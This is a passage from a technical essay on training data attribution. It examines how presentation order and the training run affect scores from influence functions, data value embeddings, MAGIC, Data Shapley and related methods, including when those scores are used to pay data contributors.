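The influence function does not account for when the run used z. In a one-weight model with a constant gradient g, curvature h and learning rate η, adding up the formula's estimates for every possible step again gives a sum that approaches g/h, the influence function. Wang and colleagues prove a similar result for many weights. The influence function therefore approximates the average effect over all positions in the run, provided that the model and its curvature were the same throughout training as at the end, but in real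 training they change a great deal.

### Working backwards from the last batch

Everything in the formula except the gradient on q depends only on the training run. Wang and colleagues call this part the data value embedding of z. It has one number for each weight, which estimates how the final value of that weight would shift without that use of z. The score for any case is the dot product of the embedding and the gradient on that case, so the cases can be chosen after training, whereas exact TracIn requires choosing them beforehand.

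Multiplying each example's gradient by thousands of Hessians would still cost too much. Wang and colleagues replace the Hessian of a batch with an approximation made from the gradients of the examples in it. This is common practice for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, though it would fail on our one-weight model, whose curvature is 1 whatever the gradients are. The embedding then becomes

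embedding of z = η_s × [∇L(z) − the sum, over all later uses y, of (∇L(y) · ∇L(z)) × embedding of y]

The formula uses each example's gradient from the step that used the example. The program starts with the last batch, where an embedding is the learning rate times the gradient, and works backward one step at a time. A running matrix stores the information needed from later steps, so the program doesn't have to compare every pair of examples.

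Because of the subtraction, later similar examples reduce an earlier one's score. Suppose all gradients have length 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. One later example with the same gradient as z reduces the length of z's embedding from 0.1 to 0.09, and twenty such examples reduce it to about 0.012. Twenty later examples with gradients at right angles to z's would leave it at 0.1. Wang and colleagues give the example of an early text about quantum computing, which loses most of its influence if many later texts cover the subject but keeps it if few do.

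An earlier example often has a larger gradient, though, because the model has not yet learned what the example shows. The two effects can cancel exactly. Suppose the ten photographs of the fluffy dog are identical, and a model trains on them one after another, in batches of one, with plain SGD and a constant learning rate. Skipping any one of them leaves the same nine updates, so all ten have the same trajectory-specific leave-one-out value. With other photographs in between or a changing learning rate, the ten values would differ, but they would probably all be small, so holding the run fixed does not solve the problem of redundant examples.

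To compute the embeddings, the training program has to store information about every example's gradient at every step. Wang and colleagues compress this information, keep it only for the network's linear layers, and treat the layers as independent of one another. For a language model with 410 million weights trained on 1% of the Pile, a large collection of text, the embeddings took 171 gigabytes. An efficient implementation of the influence function needed about as much space but was 16 times slower, because it had to recompute all the training gradients on the final model. If nobody kept the gradients, one can approximate the embeddings from saved checkpoints by treating the training between consecutive checkpoints as a single step.

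### Tests against real removal

Wang and colleagues compared the embeddings with actual removal on a tenth of the MNIST digits. They picked 100 training images at random and retrained a small network once for each image, keeping the batch order and everything else the same. In one version, they dropped the image only from the last epoch. In another, they dropped it from every epoch and added up its embeddings.

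For a small convolutional network trained for ten epochs, the rank correlation between estimated and true effects was 0.818 when an image was removed from the last epoch and 0.682 when it was removed from all ten. The last epoch is the easier test because few steps remain for errors to build up. A simpler network also gave high correlations in both tests, whereas the influence function's scores had almost no correlation with the true effects. This was expected for the last epoch, because the influence function doesn't distinguish one use of an image from another, but the scores were no better when the image was removed from the whole run.

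Knowing the order helped much less when the task was to find errors in the data. In a set of 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, 10% of them mislabelled, Wang and colleagues measured how often each score ranked a mislabelled photograph above a correctly labelled one. Guessing would give 0.5. The embeddings scored 0.667 and the influence function 0.654, a difference well within the variation between trials. The best result, 0.760, came from a method that uses only each photograph's nearest neighbours and not the training run. One would expect this if an example's place in the order has no bearing on whether its label is wrong.

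The embeddings worked better for choosing which photographs to train on. A classifier trained on their top 20% reached an accuracy of 0.391, compared with 0.350 for a random 20% and 0.320 for the 20% chosen using the influence function. Wang and colleagues suggest that order dependence helps here because similar photographs get different scores depending on when the run used them, which keeps the top 20% from filling up with near-duplicates.

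### Three phases in a language model

Wang and colleagues used Pythia-410M, the language model with 410 million weights, to measure how much influence an example has at different points in a run. They scored each example by its estimated effect on the final model's loss on held-out text from the Pile, then averaged the scores within each training batch. The averages were very high briefly at the start, while the loss was falling fast. They then dropped and stayed low for a long stretch before rising gradually towards the end of the run.

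Wang and colleagues attribute the high influence of the earliest examples to their large gradients, which move the weights a long way. Later gradients soon become too small to undo all of this movement. In the long middle of training, gradients are about the same size from one step to the next, so an example's influence depends mostly on how much training is still to come. An example near the end keeps more of its influence because few later examples can replace what it taught. They distinguish this loss of influence from a model forgetting old material when it trains on something new, because an example loses the most influence when the later data resemble it.

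They also trained the model on batches of the candidates whose gradients best matched those of held-out text. Selecting batches this way only during the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 gave 96% of the improvement from doing it throughout, and doing it only during the first 2,000 steps gave about half. This supports the idea that the data matter more at the beginning and end of training, although it concerns whole batches and provides little evidence about any one example.

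Wang and colleagues divided the scores by the learning rate before comparing them, so the three phases do not directly show where in a run the most responsible example is likely to be. An example's actual effect depends on the learning rate, which in this run rose from a low value over the first 2,000 steps and later fell. Without the division, the scores of the very first and very last examples would be lower than the three phases suggest.

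The late rise also depends on the model and data. It appeared when Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 from scratch on the Pile or on Wikitext-103, a set of Wikipedia articles. When they continued training a pretrained GPT-2 on the Pile, there was no late rise. It did appear when they continued training on Wikitext-103 for three epochs, probably because the model was overfitting this smaller dataset.

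All of these effects are estimates. The MNIST networks used plain SGD, but the language models used AdamW, for which the formula is wrong. Wang and colleagues also did not check the language-model scores against the effects of actually removing examples.

### One text, three epochs and two names

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 for three epochs on Wikitext-103. As the case to explain, they used a copy of a training text about a military video game. After the first epoch, the highest-scoring training text was a similar one about the history of a war. After the second and third epochs, it was the identical text.

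They explain that the run used the copy during the low middle stretch of the first epoch, and that later texts then reduced its influence. So the most responsible example changed within a single run, depending on when influence was measured.

The first answer is not necessarily a mistake, even though an exact copy seems the obvious explanation. K and Søgaard had objected to the rule that a copy must always rank first. If the model later learned much the same thing from several other texts, skipping the copy might have mattered less than skipping the war history. Settling this would require removing each text in turn and finishing the epoch again, which the paper does not report doing. The influence function's list for the same case had a text about popular music in second place, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the function's tendency to rank examples with large gradients highly.

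### Reweighting the data through a fixed run

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) use the term single-model attribution for predicting how one specific model would have turned out if its training data had been different. When training runs vary at random, part of the variation in a model's output doesn't depend on the choice of data, so no method can predict it from the data. Fixing the starting weights and the order of the training examples removes this part, which makes perfect prediction possible in principle.

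In their method, every training example has an importance, which is 1 if the example counts normally and 0 if it is absent. MAGIC computes how the model's output on a case would change if one raised or lowered each importance very slightly. It does this by going backwards through the entire run:

1. Compute how sensitive the output is to the final weights and to the optimizer's memory.
2. Load the weights, memory and batch from the previous step, and work out how a small change in the importance of each example in the batch would have affected the output through that step.
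3. Work out how sensitive the output is to the weights and memory from before the step, and repeat from there until the start of the run.
4. Add up the contributions for each example over all the steps that used it.

The calculation includes Adam's running averages, so it doesn't have to treat the optimizer as SGD. It also avoids the approximate Hessians and compressed gradients used in data value embedding. In a one-epoch run, the result for an example is a first-order approximation of its trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect. With more epochs, the result covers all uses of the example together.

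To test MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom retrained each model many times, each time leaving out a random 1% of the training data and keeping everything else fixed, and compared the predicted and actual losses on test cases. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between the two was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the best existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a two-billion-weight language model that they fine-tuned to follow instructions, it was 0.97, and the existing methods did no better than guessing. The existing methods try to predict the average over many runs, so the comparison partly tests them on a task they were not built for. MAGIC's predictions got worse as the share of removed data grew to 20%, because a straight-line estimate is less accurate for larger changes.

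These figures are for groups of examples. Removing 1% of CIFAR-10 means removing 500 photographs at once, and the predicted effect is the sum of their scores. Such a close match would be hard to get if the individual scores were mostly wrong, but it doesn't show whether the top-ranked photograph had a larger effect than the second.

Explaining one case with MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For one CIFAR-10 photograph, MAGIC took 15 minutes on a single graphics processor, and the older methods took 20 to 100 times as long. But the older methods can reuse most of their work for further cases, while MAGIC has to go back through the run each time, so explaining 1,000 decisions with it would take as much computation as 3,000 to 5,000 training runs.

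MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's importance must not make its estimated effect jump. Many standard ways of training a network are not smooth. Mlodozeniec and colleagues had objected to fixing the run because training is chaotic. The results for MAGIC show that a fixed run can be very predictable, but they cover only smooth training procedures, some of which required changes to the usual recipe. One workaround is to train normally for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point. The method then cannot score the data from those steps, and in Pythia-410M the first few hundred steps fell in the phase of highest influence.

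A perfect method for single models would also give expected influence, since one could average its results over many seeds. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that one cannot work backward from the average to what happened in a particular run.

SOURCE, which Bae and others published in 2024, is a cheaper compromise. It divides the run into a few segments and treats the gradients and the curvature as roughly constant within each. With a constant g, h and η, the total shift in a one-weight model after K steps is

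(1 − (1 − ηh)^K) × g/h

One can therefore compute the effect of a whole segment at once. For a very long segment, the result is the influence function's g/h. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) note in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* that the influence function and SOURCE rely on similar calculations with an inverse Hessian, and offer a more accurate method for both. SOURCE can distinguish an early segment from a late one, but it doesn't account for an example's exact place within its segment.

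### How accurate the estimates are

In May 2026, Deng and colleagues compared estimates of trajectory-specific leave-one-out with the results of actually removing examples, and sorted the errors by source. The formula may not match how the model was trained, most importantly because it assumes SGD when the optimizer was AdamW. The straight-line approximation adds error even when the formula assumes the right optimizer. Rounding and small differences between repeated computations on the same hardware also add error, but Deng and colleagues found this effect relatively small.

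Leaving out an example changes AdamW's running averages as well as the weights, and those averages affect many later steps, so correcting the formula for AdamW takes more than changing the learning rate. The corrected formula, AdamW-influence, tracks the weights and both averages together through the rest of the run. For models trained with AdamW, the table gives the rank correlation between each formula's estimates and the real effect of removing an example.

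| Model and data | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| | 0.0001 | 0.242 | 0.294 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| | 0.0001 | 0.122 | 0.511 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| | 0.00005 | 0.432 | 0.825 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
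| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| | 0.000002 | 0.197 | 0.342 |
| | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The AdamW formula did better in every row, and for GPT-2 it nearly doubled the correlation. The largest relative gain was sixfold, for the convolutional network at the highest learning rate, but it only raised the correlation from 0.015 to 0.090.

The learning rate affected accuracy at least as much as the choice of formula did. Both formulas were far more accurate at low learning rates, because small steps keep the altered run close to the original. But presentation order also has less effect as the learning rate falls, so the estimates are most reliable where order matters least. At 0.001, a common learning rate for Adam, even the corrected formula gave poor estimates for the MNIST networks.

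An estimate's accuracy also depends on the example's place in the run. On the MNIST networks, the AdamW formula ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly for the last few steps, at all three learning rates. It did worse for earlier batches because each later step adds a little more error. A ranking of the whole dataset therefore mixes reliable scores for late examples with much less reliable ones for early examples. The high-influence phase at the start of Pythia-410M's training also calls for caution, because the estimates there had to account for the most later steps and assumed the wrong optimizer.

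Wang and colleagues proved that the error in the estimated weights stays below a fixed limit however long the run is. Their proof assumes that the learning rate and the curvature both decrease during training, and that longer runs use a lower maximum learning rate. The error can therefore still grow over the remaining steps of a given run, and the limit can be too high to distinguish two examples with similar scores.

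Deng and colleagues also derived an estimate of each example's error that doesn't require retraining. It sums the approximate error from every later step, and on the MNIST networks it had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the size of the true error. The estimate could warn a user that a score is unreliable, but it measures the error in all the weights together, and the ranking depends only on the part that affects the case being explained.

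Someone choosing training data during a run can avoid much of the error by looking only a few steps ahead. Deng and colleagues scored candidate examples by their predicted effect K steps later instead of at the end of training. In a test on MNIST, the best of four values for K was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001. A short horizon is less useful for explaining a finished model's decision, because the example may have been used thousands of steps before the end of training.

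### When only the final model is available

The methods so far require records of the training run, but many people have only a finished model they downloaded. Someone with only the final weights and the data can't find out what an example contributed, because retraining requires the training program and tracing the run requires checkpoints. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes measuring how sensitive the finished model is to the example.

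They do this by training the model a little further, once on all the data and once without the example, and comparing the outputs. Both runs are needed because further training changes most models even when no example is removed. The result also depends on the order of the data in this extra training, which Wei and colleagues regard as a nuisance, so they average over many random orders.

This measurement depends on the original order only through the weights it produced. The two one-weight runs used the values 10 and 8 in opposite orders, but both ended at 9. Further training would therefore affect both runs in the same way, pulling the weight towards 8 if the 10 were left out and towards 10 if the 8 were left out.

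Even this more modest quantity is hard to estimate. Wei and colleagues averaged over 100 orders and compared the results with several gradient-based scores on photographs, film reviews and tables of data. The gradient dot product often matched further training well at first, but less well as the training continued. The match declined less for scores based on the influence function, but it was never as close as that of the best simple scores at their peak. The match was much weaker for photographs and text than for tables.

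Averaging over more orders brought the results of further training closer to all of these scores. That makes sense, because a score computed from the final weights doesn't depend on the order of any later training.

It is also unclear how much further training to use. The effect of one example may be too small to measure after too little training, but after too much, the result describes a new model instead of the one somebody wanted to explain.

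### Learners that choose their own later data

Trajectory-specific leave-one-out assumes that the later batches would have been the same without the example. With a fixed dataset, one can keep them the same. But in reinforcement learning, and in some later stages of language model training, the data depend on what the model does, so leaving out an example would also change the later data.

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (April 2026) distinguishes two ways to measure a training example's effect. The first, replay, cancels the example's update and then trains on the recorded later data. The second keeps the history up to and including the example, cancels its update, and lets the learner collect new data from there. If later data do not depend on the learner, both use the same later data. Otherwise, replay misses the part of the effect that comes through the learner's choices.

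A two-armed bandit, one of the simplest learners of this kind, shows the difference. In each round it picks arm 1 or arm 0, and if that arm gives a reward, the learner becomes more likely to pick it again. Suppose arm 1 always gives a reward and arm 0 never does, and the learner starts with a 50% chance of picking arm 1. Under the paper's update rule, with a learning rate of 0.5, picking arm 1 in the first round raises this chance to about 73%. Picking it again in the second round raises the chance to 84%.

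If we cancel the first reward's update and replay the second round as it happened, the learner goes from 50% to 73%, so the first reward seems to have added 11 percentage points. But without that update, the learner would have had only a 50% chance of picking arm 1 in the second round. If we let it choose again, it ends at 61.6% on average, compared with 81.3% when we keep the first update and also average over the second choice. The first reward therefore added almost 20 points.

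Part of this difference arises because the replay used only one possible second round. Averaging the replay effect over both second rounds, weighting each by how likely the original learner was to produce it, gives about 14 points. The remaining 5 or so come from the change in what the learner would choose. The paper proves that the full effect always splits into an average over replays and a correction for the shift in later data. It also describes a bandit problem in which replayed and fresh data give effects of opposite sign, so an example that appears helpful in a replay can have done harm.

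More replays cannot always fill the gap. The paper proves that the full effect can remain unknown even if one knows the result of replaying every possible continuation and how likely the original learner was to produce each, because one may still not know how the changed learner would have altered those probabilities. One can sometimes work this out. If the learner affects its data only through its choices, and the records include the probability of each choice, one can reweight the recorded data to represent the changed learner. This works only if the original learner had some chance of making every choice that the changed one might make. It fails if the learner also affects its situations or rewards in unrecorded ways.

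## Whether the named example is special in itself or only in one run

Suppose two engineers train the cat classifier on the same photographs, with the same starting weights but different shuffles. For the same mistake, one run names a photograph of a dog on a sofa, and the other names a cat with a wrong label. Neither photograph changed between the runs, which suggests a short argument:

1. An intrinsic quality of a training example stays the same when someone reorders the data.
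2. The most responsible example can change when someone reorders the data.
3. Being the most responsible example is therefore not an intrinsic quality, and the name alone cannot report one.

The first premise is nearly true by definition, since a photograph's brightness and the correctness of its label don't depend on what the training program does. The second premise holds for every measure that uses the training path or the resulting weights, although how often the named example changes depends on the measure and on how close the top scores are.

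The conclusion would be true even if order had no effect, because "most responsible" is a comparison, like "tallest person in the room". If a stronger example is added to the dataset, the old one is no longer the most responsible, even though the example itself hasn't changed. But height is still a quality of the person, and the score used to choose the example might likewise reflect something stable about it.

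A defender of the named example can accept that the result depends on order and reply that one run is a noisy measurement of a stable quality. A student's mark in one exam depends partly on which questions came up, and we still treat it as evidence of ability. The reply is fair, because a result that depends on order can also depend on something stable. How much we can learn from the example named in one run depends on how large the stable part is.

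Lucky questions make an exam mark an inaccurate measure of the student, but a photograph that moved the weights a long way because it came first really did have that effect in that model. This is why Khadivpour and colleagues defend dependence on the run. Variation between runs is part of the answer when we are asking about the model, and counts as error only when we are asking about the photograph itself.

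### Splitting the variation in the scores

One can measure the part of an example's score that is stable across runs by training a model with every combination of several sets of starting weights and several presentation orders, then scoring the same examples for the same case in every run. K and Søgaard changed one factor at a time, so their results cannot show whether an order has the same effect from different starting weights. The numbers in this table are invented.

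| Example | Weights 1, order 1 | Weights 1, order 2 | Weights 2, order 1 | Weights 2, order 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17 | 11 | 15 | 9 | 13 |
| B | 10 | 12 | 10 | 12 | 11 |
| C | 6 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Average | 11 | 9 | 11 | 9 | 10 |

The squared distances of the 12 scores from the overall average of 10 add up to 156. We can divide this total by source:

- **Example.** The averages of A, B and C differ from 10 by 3, 1 and −4. Over four runs, this contributes 4 × (9 + 1 + 16) = 104, or 67%.
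- **Order.** Scores average 11 in order 1 and 9 in order 2, which contributes 12 × 1 = 12, or 8%.
- **Interaction of example and order.** After we allow for both averages, A is 2 too high in order 1 and 2 too low in order 2, and B is the reverse. This contributes 8 × 4 = 32, or 21%.
- **Interaction of example and starting weights.** The remaining 8, or 5%, comes from A doing slightly better with the first set of weights and C with the second.

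The ranking does not change if the order raises or lowers every score by the same amount. Only interactions between example and order can change it, because they affect some examples more than others. In this table, differences between the examples account for two thirds of the variation in scores, but the order alone determines which example is named, A in order 1 and B in order 2.

Most of the share that belongs to the examples themselves comes from C, which scores low in every run. With only A and B, that share falls from 67% to 15%, and the share from the interaction with order rises to 62%. Anyone defending a single name should therefore calculate these shares for the leading candidates only, not for the whole dataset.

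A real test would need many cases to explain, more than two orders, and more than two sets of weights. It should also repeat a few runs exactly, because small differences in the hardware's calculations would otherwise look like an interaction. If the interaction with order were large, one could plot each example's score against its position in the run. A curve that reappeared in every order would mean part of the apparent noise was a predictable effect of timing.

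### What wrong labels reveal about the stable part

An experiment by Khadivpour and colleagues gives evidence that part of an example's influence is stable across runs. They took 1,000 Fashion-MNIST images, flipped 10% of the labels at random, and trained a small network to distinguish T-shirts and tops from shirts. They then ranked the images by how much each had changed the weights in the network's first layer, and simulated a person who checks the images in that order and corrects any wrong labels. After the first 20% of the images, the simulated person had found 24 more wrong labels than one checking in random order.

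Checking 200 images at random would find about 20 of the 100 wrong labels, so checking the 200 top-ranked images must have found about 44. Roughly 44% of the wrongly labelled images were therefore in the top fifth of the ranking, compared with about 17% of the correctly labelled ones. The labels were wrong before training began, and a ranking that depended only on the shuffle could not have placed them in the top fifth more often than chance. The weight changes must therefore partly reflect something about the images that existed before training.

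But about 156 of the 200 top images had correct labels, so calling a random one of them mislabelled would be wrong almost four times out of five. The highest-ranked images may have been mislabelled more often, but the reported figure covers the whole top fifth. Another shuffle could also move an image from 1st place to 50th without changing the number of wrong labels in that fifth.

The experiment also tests a different ranking from the one used to explain a decision. It adds up weight changes across the first layer to produce one list for the whole dataset, whereas an explanation looks up the top example for one highly activated weight. The finding that large weight changes are more common among wrongly labelled images helps someone who has time to check 200 images, but it does not show that the image named for a particular error caused that error.

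### Free of order but still not intrinsic

A score can be independent of presentation order and still fail to describe an example in itself. Data Shapley, which Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, proposed for valuing training data, is a good illustration. It applies the Shapley value, a rule for dividing what a group earns among its members. Let V(S) be the performance of a model after training on the set of examples S, for instance its accuracy on a test set. Then

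Data Shapley value of z = the average of V(S with z) − V(S) over all joining orders

Here S contains the examples that joined before z. To estimate the average, one draws a random joining order, trains a model on the first example, then another on the first two, and so on, and credits each example with the improvement when it joined. One then repeats this with new orders. Ghorbani and Zou save time by stopping each order once further examples hardly improve the model.

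These are imaginary orders in which examples might enter a dataset, not the order in which SGD uses them. Each model in the calculation has its own training run, which may shuffle the data in any way. If the learning algorithm is permutation-invariant, the shuffles don't change the value. If it isn't, V(S) varies from run to run and must also be averaged over runs.

Suppose a dataset contains one useful example, which raises performance from 0 to 1, so its value is 1. Now somebody adds an exact copy. Whichever joins first raises performance by 1, and the other adds nothing. Each joins first in half of the orders, so each is worth 0.5. The original has lost half its value, although neither it nor the order of any training run has changed. With ten identical photographs of the fluffy dog, each would be worth 0.1.

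Data Shapley avoids the zero scores that leave-one-out influence gives to exact copies, but the value it gives an example still depends on the rest of the data. Ghorbani and Zou acknowledge this, and say the value also depends on the learning algorithm and the measure of performance. They consider this dependence desirable because a patient's record could be more useful for predicting whether people develop heart disease than for predicting the age at which they do.

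Averaging over shuffles of the training data can show that an example tends to matter most when we train this kind of model on this dataset, not just that it mattered most in one run. This answers only part of the objection to the named example, because adding copies of the example or changing the model could still make the broader claim false.

Ghorbani and Zou also looked for mislabelled examples, which should have low values because they make the model worse. In three datasets, each with a different model, the mislabelled examples were among those with the lowest values. Leave-one-out influence found them reasonably well for logistic regression, but for the other two models it did about as well as checking examples at random.

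### Data Shapley for one run

Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, adapted the idea to a specific trained model. Their method, In-Run Data Shapley, treats every training step as a separate game whose players are the examples in the batch. The value of any group of examples is how much the loss on a chosen case would have fallen at that step if the update had used only that group. The Shapley value divides the total fall among the members of the batch, and an example's score is the sum of its shares over the run.

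If one approximates the fall in loss by its slope, the score is the same as the gradient form of TracIn. A more accurate version also uses the curvature of the loss on the case, H:

share of z at one step ≈ η × ∇L(q) · ∇L(z) − (η²/2) × ∇L(z)ᵀ × H × (sum of the gradients in the batch)

The subtraction reduces the credit of examples that resemble others in their batch. In the earlier batch of A = 10 and B = 8, with a starting weight of 0 and the case 9, the credits calculated from the slope alone added up to more than the actual fall of 30.375. Averaging that batch at a learning rate of 0.5 is the same as summing it at η = 0.25. With the curvature included, A gets 16.875 and B gets 13.5, which add up exactly to the fall.

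The division is fair within a batch, but the shuffle determines which examples share a batch. Suppose two contributors each supply a photograph with the value 10. If both photographs are in the same batch, the loss on the case falls from 40.5 to 8, and each gets 16.25. If they come in successive batches of one, the first gets 32.5 and the second gets 6.875. That is almost five times as much for the first, even though the photographs are identical. This is consistent with the Shapley value's guarantee of equal shares for interchangeable players, because photographs in different batches are not interchangeable.

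The slope-only version adds very little training time, and the version with curvature roughly doubles training time. Both need either the cases before training starts or saved checkpoints. The fast calculation assumes SGD, and Wang and colleagues suggest using SGD as a stand-in when the optimizer is Adam. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) notes that the original method does not extend directly to Adam, so the stand-in gives only an approximate account of a run that used Adam.

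Scores from one run can still be useful for another. Wang and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model on about ten billion tokens (pieces of words) from the Pile and scored the texts against its validation set. The curvature version gave about 16% of the texts a harmful overall score. When they removed those texts and trained again, they reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer steps. Like the flipped labels, this is evidence that one run's scores contain some stable information about large groups of examples.

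### When an example helps early and harms later

A single number that each run measures with some error, as assumed so far, may not be enough to describe the stable quality. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) argue in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* that networks learn in stages, and that an example can help with a case at one stage and harm it at another.

The simplest experiment used a small network that learned the features of eight objects, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine. The network learned to separate animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, and then dogs from cats. Training on the dog helped the network learn the sparrow while it was learning what animals have in common, but made the sparrow harder to learn once it had to tell mammals from birds.

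Lee and colleagues mainly used the Bayesian influence function, which slightly varies the weights of a saved model and records whether the losses on two examples rise and fall together. They also removed one object at a time, retrained the network, and compared the losses throughout training. Influence changed in a similar pattern, so the changes of sign did not come only from their measure.

They also removed the dog for just 100 of the 10,000 epochs, starting at different times. Removing it around epoch 3,000 harmed learning about the cat the most, while removing it around epoch 6,000 helped the most. The most important period for the sparrow came earlier. But they measured the change in loss during each gap, so the test does not show how much of the effect remained in the final model.

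The network used all eight objects at every step, so there was no shuffle. The experiment shows that timing matters, and a shuffle is one way timing can differ between runs. When a model trains for a single epoch, the shuffle determines when it trains on each example. If large models behave like this network, reordering the data could change whether an example helps or harms, as well as how much.

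Lee and colleagues found similar changes in Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights. Very early in training, training on opening brackets helped the model learn closing brackets, and vice versa. This effect soon reversed as the model began to distinguish them. Influence among tokens that continue a repeated pattern grew from about step 128 until about step 30,000 and then declined.

They also trained their own copy of the model and gave repeated patterns more weight at different times. The extra weight sped up the formation of the attention heads that continue such patterns, and it did so much more when applied just as those heads began to form than when applied earlier. This is stronger evidence that timing matters than a curve of estimated influence, because they changed the timing directly while using the same kind of data.

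A single lifetime score can hide that an example helped early in training and hurt later. Suppose the dog lowers the loss on the sparrow by 5 early in training and raises it by 4 later, while another example steadily lowers it by a total of 2. If we add the signed changes, the dog scores 1 and the other example scores 2, so the explanation names the other example. If we add the absolute changes, the dog scores 9 and the explanation names the dog, but the score doesn't distinguish help from harm.

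A defender of lifetime scores could argue that only the total effect matters, because the user has only the final model. Lee and colleagues accept that a total may correctly reflect an example's cumulative impact. Their objection is stronger when someone wants to know how the model acquired an ability, or when in training to use certain data. The objection also affects the noisy-reading defence, because an example's stable quality might be a curve over training. Two runs could then give different scores only because they sampled the same curve at different points.

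### Matching the measure to the use

Much of the disagreement about order dependence is over what the score is for. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* lists three choices that define any such measure: what unit gets the credit, what happens to later data after a change, and which result counts. The unit might be an example or one use of it, and the result might be one decision or the quality of the final model. The following table suggests measures for four common uses.

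| Use | What to hold fixed | Suitable measure | A direct check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining this model's answer | The starting weights and order of its run | Trajectory-specific leave-one-out | Repeat the run without that use of the example |
| Cleaning data | Nothing from a particular run | A ranking averaged over several runs | Have people inspect the top group |
| Predicting the effect of removal | Whatever will stay the same in the next run | Expected influence, or the change in the whole distribution of results | Remove the data and train several new models |
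| Paying contributors | Whatever the contract specifies | A Shapley value for each contributor | See whether equal contributions earn equal amounts |

Dependence on the run is appropriate when explaining one model, but a step-change score can name an example whose effect later examples undid. Trajectory-specific leave-one-out accounts for those later steps. Because the explanation names only one example, a developer who kept the full record of the run could also test it by repeating the run without that example.

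When cleaning data, people can tolerate many false alarms because they look at the images before changing anything. Scores from one run are often good enough for deciding what to look at first. Averaging scores over several runs is worth the extra computation if single runs miss different errors.

Predicting the effect of removing an example requires knowing how the next training run will differ from the current one. If a company deletes a contributor's photographs and retrains with a new seed, the effect calculated for the old run is only one possible outcome. If it reuses the old seed and batches, that calculation is more relevant.

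### Paying contributors for one run

The dispute over run-specific credit has the clearest practical consequences when money depends on the score. In *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019) proposed using the Shapley value to divide profits among people who supply data and to decide compensation after a data breach. They had in mind values based on retraining.

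Wang and colleagues argue for crediting examples by their effect in the actual training run. A company deploys and earns revenue from one model, so an average over models that nobody uses may not reflect what its data suppliers contributed. The average can also be noisy. In-Run scores add up to the total fall in loss, so they are easy to convert into shares of a fixed sum.

They also want payment to cover more than copying. One of their tests used newly written texts that were similar in topic to an original training text but shared little of its wording. When they scored the training texts for these new texts, the original ranked about 142nd to 146th on average out of about 320,000, compared with about 20,917th when they ranked by shared words. They conclude that some data owners should receive royalties even when a model's output doesn't resemble their work. But a high score is an estimate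 of how much a training text contributed to predicting another text, and whether that contribution deserves a royalty is a legal and moral question.

Wang and colleagues describe In-Run scores as deterministic, unlike values based on retraining. The scores are deterministic only because their definition includes the run's random choices. A second run on the same data with different random choices would give different scores, and neither set would be wrong. Contributors would find such scores less reassuring than ones that agreed between runs.

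The argument against paying by run is that contributors cannot influence the shuffle. The contributors of the two identical photographs would earn 32.5 and 6.875, and the difference would be due to a random number. The arrangement is fair before training in the sense that both have the same expected payment, but afterwards it looks like a lottery. The learning-rate schedule makes this worse because a contributor whose data came in the last few batches could earn almost nothing.

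A developer who chooses the seed also has some control over who gets paid, because it could try several seeds or put certain suppliers' data where the learning rate is lowest. Committing to a seed before suppliers submit their data would prevent some of this, but suppliers who contribute equally would still not be paid equally.

The risk is much smaller for large suppliers. Suppose each photograph's score typically varies between runs by twice its average, independently of the others. The total for 10,000 photographs of equal average value would vary by only about 2%, while a person who supplied one photograph would face the full variation. Paying small contributors the average for a group of similar photographs would spread the risk among them, but it would ignore real differences within the group.

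Even with order removed from the calculation, an example's value would still depend on how many copies of it are in the data. If two contributors supply the same useful example, each gets half of the example's Data Shapley value. If one of them submits a second copy, each of the three copies is worth a third, so that contributor gets two thirds. Counting each contributor as one player prevents this, because the second copy adds nothing to the contributor's data. Ghorbani and Zou allow this grouping by letting a "source" of data contain any number of examples.

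For payment, the stronger case is for valuing all the data each contributor supplies and averaging over several runs where possible. If only one run is possible, the contract should state in advance that payment will depend partly on luck.

### A margin, a group or a stage instead of one name

An explanation could also include the margin between the first and second scores. This would expose near-ties, but a margin from one run can still mislead. In the invented table, A leads B by 7 in the first run but loses to B in half of the runs. A user would need to know how much the difference varies, for example that A ranked first in two of four runs and led by 2 on average. If the explanation concerns only one model, other runs are irrelevant, and the margin should be compared with the error of the estimate.

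Reporting a group works well when several examples can replace one another. "These ten photographs of one fluffy dog" is almost as easy to understand as a single photograph, and the answer doesn't depend on which came first. The developer should measure the effect of removing all ten together, because their separate leave-one-out scores could all be close to zero. The developer should also choose the group for a reason that doesn't depend on the scores, such as a common source or strong resemblance. Otherwise, the developer can get almost any answer by changing which examples are in the group.

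In Ghorbani and Zou's example with medical data from 22 health centres in the United Kingdom, the Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer. Age was the strongest predictor in the data as a whole, but Nottingham patients with and without the diagnosis did not differ significantly in age. Ghorbani and Zou suggest that this explains the negative value. They could investigate the result for a whole centre much more easily than if they had only had the name of a single patient.

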